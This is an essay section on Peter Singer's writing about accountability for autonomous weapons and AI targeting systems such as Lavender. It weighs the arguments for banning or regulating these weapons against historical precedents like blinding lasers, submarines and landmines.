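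Singer's test of what a reasonable person could guess gives a partial reply. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose is to blame when it bites someone, even if he could not know whom it would bite. Likewise, a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can fairly be held responsible for releasing it. But he would be guilty of recklessness, not of murdering prisoners, so nobody would answer for the murder itself. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also replies to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility. This is close to Singer's proposal to track authority from the designer to the commander.

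Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than campaigners might like. In 2007 he accepted that fire-and-forget weapons raised no new ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He was worried about machines that act for reasons of their own. Interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen the petrol station and decided that the drone should attack gas cylinders. If he is right, there is no accountability gap in that case and Singer's rules would be enough to assign blame, though Sparrow still wants a ban.

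Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes a legal argument that does not depend on the machine having reasons of its own. A commander who deliberately used a robot to massacre civilians would be guilty of a crime, but one whose robot killed civilians unexpectedly would usually lack the necessary intent. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But a robot cannot commit a crime, and the commander might have been unable to foresee or stop the attack.

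Victims could try to sue, but Human Rights Watch found that in the United States the military is immune from suits over combat in wartime and acts in foreign countries. Contractors are also immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. A fund that paid victims regardless of fault would avoid these obstacles, but it would not punish anyone.

Singer answers some of this. Human Rights Watch was mostly describing existing law, while Singer was proposing new law. If careless programmers and commanders could go to prison, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone meant to kill. The F-16 case shows that armies can already punish carelessness, but that pilot had broken a rule. Human Rights Watch is worried about a commander who breaks no rule because he uses an approved weapon in the approved way. The governments that want these weapons would also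 have to pass the new laws. Singer does not say which court would try the commander, whether contractors would lose their immunity, or how to find the guilty programmer in a large team.

### Target selection in Gaza

Singer applied his view to current wars in Defense One's *The AI revolution is already here* (2024). One of his examples, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, was an autonomous weapon. It was built to find and attack 64 types of military object without human oversight in places where jamming kept other drones from working. His examples from Gaza were systems that chose targets for people to attack.

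His information came from +972 Magazine, which had interviewed Israeli soldiers. A system called the Gospel marked buildings for bombing. Another, Lavender, used data such as phone records and membership of WhatsApp groups to score people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas. It reportedly marked 37,000 people. A third, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man came home, where the air force could bomb him. Soldiers said that the army accepted between 15 and 100 expected civilian casualties per strike. According to GZERO Media, the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed but told CNN that it was not using AI to identify terrorists.

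In the Defense One article, Singer wrote that AI would change much about war but not human accountability. He pointed out that people had decided to worry less about civilian casualties and to tolerate a reported error rate of 10%. He compared blaming the algorithm to the excuses driverless car companies make when their badly designed cars kill people.

This is persuasive about the officers who set the policy. If the error rate held for the whole list, they accepted that Lavender would wrongly mark about 3,700 people. It is less helpful in deciding who answers for the death of any one of those people. According to +972, the officers who approved individual targets often took about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man. Such an officer authorised the strike but had hardly any chance of noticing a mistake. Singer himself says in the article that neither the machine nor its operator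 can effectively explain the machine's decisions.

A month earlier, in an Asahi Shimbun interview excerpted in New America's *Peter Singer* (2024), he had said that AI raised a new moral question of "machine permissibility", or what a machine, as opposed to a human, should be allowed to do. This is separate from who is responsible. Israel could punish officers for every mistake Lavender made and still not have decided whether software should choose people to kill. In his article, Singer is firm about responsibility, but on permissibility he only calls for "frameworks".

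### Responsible but not in control

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Singer argued that no government was likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could feed it false information. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in 2024 that AI should never have that authority. But Singer's main reason was political. He argued that leaders are too sure of themselves to give up the most important decision of their lives, and would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment.

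Singer was more worried that leaders would decide badly. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, could cut the time for responding to a nuclear attack from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Singer therefore accepts that a person can have full authority over a decision and still be unable to make it well.

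A false report about a Chinese ship shows a problem with his confidence in leaders' own judgment. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a CNN investigation into an incident during that year's war with Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship because an analyst who had used AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. The false report had shaped the judgment of the people involved, so nobody had to go against their own judgment to follow a machine. CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst had used the AI or who caught the mistake. Because someone did catch it, the case also shows that human checks can work, though only just.

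On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause, and that the role of Maven, the AI system the Pentagon uses to organise its targeting, is still unclear. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every minute and a half. Singer's June article discusses the speed of the campaign but not the school.

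Commanders in the war chose to fight at the speed of AI targeting and can answer for it, so Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, goes too far in concluding that AI targeting had removed the moral agent from the end of the kill chain. This is Singer's view, and Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, agrees that responsibility in war "remains a human affair". But she thinks it is wrong to start by asking how to make weapons comply with the law, and would rather ask whether today's choices are leading to a more violent future.

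Singer does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in any of these texts, and a government could meet his demand for responsibility without such control. He insists on only one of Article 36's conditions for it, that someone must answer for the result. A government could name an officer who would go to prison for anything a weapon did, and then launch a weapon that nobody could predict or recall. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

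Singer might reply that no sensible officer would accept the job, and that the fear of prison would make armies demand weapons they could control. This deterrence, which he hoped for in 2009, works only if officers expect prosecution, and the F-16 case gives them little reason to. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that new rules have to cover more than what any individual intended, because many of these weapons are black boxes that adapt to their surroundings.

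If responsibility also has to be fair, as Sparrow insists, Singer needs most of what Article 36 asks for, because it is hard to justify punishing an officer for a mistake he had no means of noticing. Requiring a human to authorise every lethal shot, as Singer proposed in 2009, is not enough, since humans reportedly approved Lavender's targets too. After Minab, Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the software so that it would review its own intelligence again before recommending a target. This change does not give the officer who approves the strike any more time.

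## Singer on banning or regulating autonomous weapons

Singer's 2009 rule that a human must authorise every lethal shot is close to what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants. Yet he doubts that states would agree to an international ban and keep to it. Other critics, such as Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, think a ban would be wrong even if it worked.

### Singer's statements from 2009 to 2016

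In February 2009, Singer still thought a ban on armed autonomous robots was possible. He wrote in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that governments had to "either enact a ban on such systems soon" or start working out legal answers for dealing with them. He thought states might one day ban these robots as they had banned chemical weapons, simply because the world did not want them around, or might ban only certain types, such as robots with no metal in them, which would be hard to detect and so most useful to terrorists.

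He also defended the idea of new restrictions when Steven Metz of the Army War College reminded him that many people see international law as a way to constrain the United States. Singer answered that societies that stand by an ethical rule of law tend to win their wars.

His comparison with chemical weapons resembles an argument that campaigners make from the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision in the laws of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch applies it to blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Some experts think a weapon can be unlawful for violating the clause alone, while others use the clause only to interpret existing law. On the first view, worldwide opposition to these robots would matter legally even without a treaty.

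In a talk at the Carnegie Council that month, Singer was gloomier. He said people tend to wait for a disaster before they make rules, and noted that the Geneva Conventions came after the Holocaust and the Mine Ban Treaty after a hundred years of landmines. He also complained that arms control groups were undermining their own goal by competing with each other. When he visited Human Rights Watch for his book, two staff members argued over which rules should apply to robots, and cited the Prime Directive, a rule from *Star Trek*, instead of the Geneva Conventions.

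A year later, in *The Ethics Of Killer Apps* (2010), he saw "little chance" that states would cooperate to update the Geneva Conventions any time soon, while technology was guaranteed to advance. Countries also disagreed about what was wrong. He wrote that arming an autonomous weapon was hugely controversial in the West but not in South Korea, where Samsung had built a sentry gun that could identify and destroy moving people from 1.25 miles away and advertised it in a film set to jazzy music. Singer returned to the subject in 2014, calling for "new approaches to law, ethics, and war" in the full title of *The Five Deadly Flaws of Talking About Emerging Military Technologies*.

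Singer criticised humanitarian groups most sharply in an April 2012 interview with the International Review of the Red Cross. He said that about four years earlier, none of the organisations he interviewed had been ready or willing to talk about drones like the Predator, although the Americans had been flying it openly since 1995. He saw the same thing happening with the next generation of weapons, and said the groups would have less influence because they would react only after armies were already using them.

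Seven months later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. It cited *Wired for War* and raised doubts like Singer's about the human in the loop. The report classed a weapon as fully autonomous even under human supervision if that supervision was too limited to matter. Singer had made a similar point about crews who had a veto and did not use it. Human Rights Watch concluded, as Singer had just told the Red Cross, that states should act before the weapons arrived.

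But by 2016 Singer thought it might be too late for a ban. Diplomats met in Geneva from 11 to 15 April for their third informal meeting on autonomous weapons, which Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, described in *Report on Activities* (2016). On the last day, Singer wrote in a Vice article, *Humans Can't Escape Killer Robots, but Humans Can Be Held Accountable* (2016), that many at the meeting hoped to ban the technology and keep a human at the centre of the decision to kill, but "that ship may already have sailed".

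The evidence at the start of the article does not support Singer's claim very well. He noted that nearly everyone fighting in Iraq and Syria had used drones, including the United States, Russia, Hezbollah and the Islamic State. But people were flying those drones, and the campaign was not trying to ban remote control. Six months later, Sauer (2016) argued in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that states could still prevent autonomous weapons because only precursors existed. Russia's autonomous Molniya drones have since made Singer's claim truer.

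Some supporters of a treaty now agree with him about that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that autonomous weapons "exist now" and that armies are using them in current conflicts. Russell, who spent more than a decade working on how to verify the nuclear test ban, still wants a treaty. Such a treaty would have precedents, since states have banned some weapons after using them for decades and one before using it.

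### Blinding lasers

According to *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots modeled itself on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Landmines and cluster munitions had killed and maimed civilians for decades before states banned them. Blinding lasers are the precedent for acting early, because the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. That year a Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army was developing another, which it then cancelled.

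In the 2012 interview, Singer said that activists had given blinding lasers more attention than their impact deserved. He did not call the effort worthless, but he thought humanitarian groups tended to spend their limited resources on subjects that attracted the media and donors. He had seen the same problem in his work on child soldiers. Reports gave at least as much attention to a couple of hundred recruits aged seventeen and a half in Western armies as to tens of thousands of younger children whom armed groups had abducted and forced to burn down villages.

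This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the same groups react too late. Blinding lasers had little impact in 1995 partly because the campaign against them came early, and if the campaign succeeded, they would never have much impact. Singer could reply that activists should act early but choose technologies that matter more. By that standard, he should have welcomed the campaign against autonomous weapons, which began before armies had fielded them in large numbers and concerned a technology he ranked with gunpowder and the atomic bomb.

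His remark shows why the precedent may not apply to autonomous weapons. Generals lost very little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. But autonomous drones get around the jamming that armies in Ukraine face every day. The usefulness of such weapons, which Singer foresaw in 2009, is a better reason to expect a ban to fail than the number of drones already in use.

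The protocol is also a model for how a treaty on autonomous weapons could forbid some of them and put conditions on others. It forbids lasers designed to blind, but allows armies to use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, provided they take precautions against permanently blinding anyone.

### Submarines, landmines and the next big war

Singer gave his best argument against relying on a treaty in October 2016, in the New York Times article *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*. In the First World War, German submarines sank civilian ships without first making sure the people on board were safe. Americans thought this barbaric, and it helped bring them into the war. Afterwards the United States helped negotiate a treaty against the practice. On 7 December 1941, six hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American military ordered its own submarines to do the same to Japan. Singer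 asked what would happen to promises about robots once robots were no longer new "and we're losing".

But the treaty set rules for how navies could use submarines and did not ban them, so the example counts at least as much against the regulation Singer prefers as against a ban. If states had abolished submarines between the wars, the United States would have had none to send out that night. Britain proposed abolishing them in 1921, but France refused because they were too useful to a weaker navy.

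Holding violators accountable did not go well either. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on those violations. One reason was that Admiral Chester Nimitz had told them the Americans had fought the same way in the Pacific. It is hard to punish anyone for breaking a rule that everyone breaks, and that would also be true of a rule about robots.

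Poison gas is a better example for the campaign. States had agreed in 1925 not to use it, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield, even when losing. The treaty was probably not the main reason, since each side knew the other could retaliate with gas.

Campaigners often reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon that states already own, even in countries that never sign, and they usually cite landmines. After the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States did not join, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. But Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion. This is the situation Singer had in mind, and none of the five had even gone to war. Most of the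 more than 150 states that remain in the treaty do not border Russia.

### Cheap drones, civilian software and definitions

Singer has often pointed out how many people can get hold of military robots. He told Harper's Magazine in *Prepare for the Robot Wars* (2009) that 43 countries besides the United States had programmes to develop them, and that Hezbollah had flown at least four drones against Israel. He said anyone with a thousand dollars could build a drone about as good as the Raven, a small reconnaissance aircraft that American soldiers had used in Iraq only a few years before. Singer called this "open source" warfare because much of the technology came off the shelf.

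He made a related point in DVIDS's *Strategist Peter Singer Offers a Glimpse Into the Future*, saying that none of the new technologies was inherently governmental, military or civilian. In both cases he was describing how the technology spreads, and he did not present this as an argument against a ban. It could easily be used as one, because a treaty cannot bind Hezbollah and no government will outlaw the image recognition software in people's phones.

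The signatories of the 2015 open letter saw the same low cost as a reason for a ban. A treaty would not stop someone from building a single drone in a garage, but it could make it harder for militias to get large numbers of them by stopping arms companies from making drones by the hundred thousand and selling them abroad.

Civilian uses need not rule out a ban either. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a city can use chlorine to clean its water but an army cannot put it in shells. Checking compliance is the harder problem. Inspectors can count shells, but the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army could change after inspectors leave.

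Another common objection is that nobody can say exactly what a treaty should forbid. Singer does not make this objection in his statements about a ban. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that nobody had yet proposed a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the laws of war, so people mixed up legal, ethical and political arguments. She then offered her own definition, which suggests that she thought the problem could be solved. Simmons (2016) found that the states meeting in Geneva generally agreed that humans should keep some control but disagreed on how much the law should require, which is more a dispute about policy than about words. A state that wants to build a particular weapon also has an incentive to claim that the definition is unclear.

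### Whether a ban would be wrong

In his statements from 2009 to 2016 about a ban, Singer did not say that it would be wrong. His remark "That ship may already have sailed" is a hedged prediction about whether a ban is still possible, and someone who wanted a ban could make the same prediction.

Work, who was deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, called the campaign's demands immoral. In January 2021, as vice-chairman of a commission that advised the US government on AI, he argued that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than soldiers and so kill fewer people by accident. He thought there was a moral imperative at least to find out whether this was true. If he is right, a ban would lead to more accidental deaths.

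Singer shares a little of this hope, since he thought a robot could wait to see whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera. But he distrusts promises of cleaner wars. In *The Ethics Of Killer Apps* he quoted the English poet John Donne, who predicted in 1621 that better cannon would end wars sooner and with less bloodshed. Singer warned that such promises often prove empty and that, even if they came true, the enemy would find ways round the machines. So he does not give Work's reason for opposing a ban, or treat the weapons as a moral duty.

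Singer agrees with the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman that a ban is unlikely to work. Anderson and Waxman expected the weapons to arrive gradually but certainly, and called a sweeping ban unworkable. They wanted the United States and its partners to build shared expectations about how the weapons must perform to be lawful. They also called a ban "normatively dubious, indeed wrong", because precise weapons might spare civilians. Singer does not say that it would be a mistake to want a ban.

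He also disagrees with Washington about the existing law. Simmons reported that the United States argued a treaty was unnecessary because current international law was enough to govern these weapons. Singer wrote in 2009 that the law was "simply silent" on whether autonomous robots could carry lethal weapons, and in 2010 that the Geneva Conventions might not be ready for decisions made years before an attack and thousands of miles away. He agrees with the campaign that new law is needed, though his view of the chances of getting it is closer to that of the campaign's opponents.

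### The rules Singer wants

Singer's most concrete proposals were three rules from 2009, on human approval for lethal force, limits on self-defence and accountability. In a 2010 essay he listed questions that people in robotics ought to be able to answer, including which features a robot should and should not have, who should be allowed to buy one, what training or licence its users should need, and who is responsible when it hurts someone. He noted that young roboticists, unlike young doctors, had no professional code to consult on such matters. He did not answer these questions in the essay.

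Singer thought that other fields should follow the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 5% of its annual budget for studying the ethical, legal and social effects of its work. In the 2012 interview he described his own project to start the discussion earlier. He and his colleagues were asking scientists and the heads of military laboratories which technologies were coming, and whether each would be like the AK-47, which everyone could get, or the atomic bomb, which few could. They would then ask how armies might use these technologies, and present the results to ethicists, lawyers and religious leaders. The project might have helped governments foresee a problem, but it would not have settled what they should forbid.

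Singer's *Full Site Text* (2026), which lists his writings up to June, shows that he has also called for rules on robots used within the United States. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman. Singer wrote about it for CNN, and a month later he published an article in Vox under a headline calling for rules on how police could use robots. The list has no title about the February 2026 dispute in which Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

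The campaign has been more specific. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted to forbid weapons that would select and attack targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a treaty in two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, as well as any designed or used to attack people. The second would restrict what kinds of targets other autonomous weapons could attack, where, for how long and how many times, and would require that a human be able to intervene. Within those limits, a drone could still attack a tank without anyone's approval. Singer's 2009 rule would not have allowed that if the tank had a crew.

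According to the headline of his Vice article, accountability is what remains if humans cannot escape the weapons. A treaty like the one the ICRC recommends would make it easier to hold people accountable by giving prosecutors a clear rule to enforce. An officer who sent a drone to hunt people, or left it searching a town for longer than the treaty allowed, would have broken the law even if he could not have foreseen whom it would kill.
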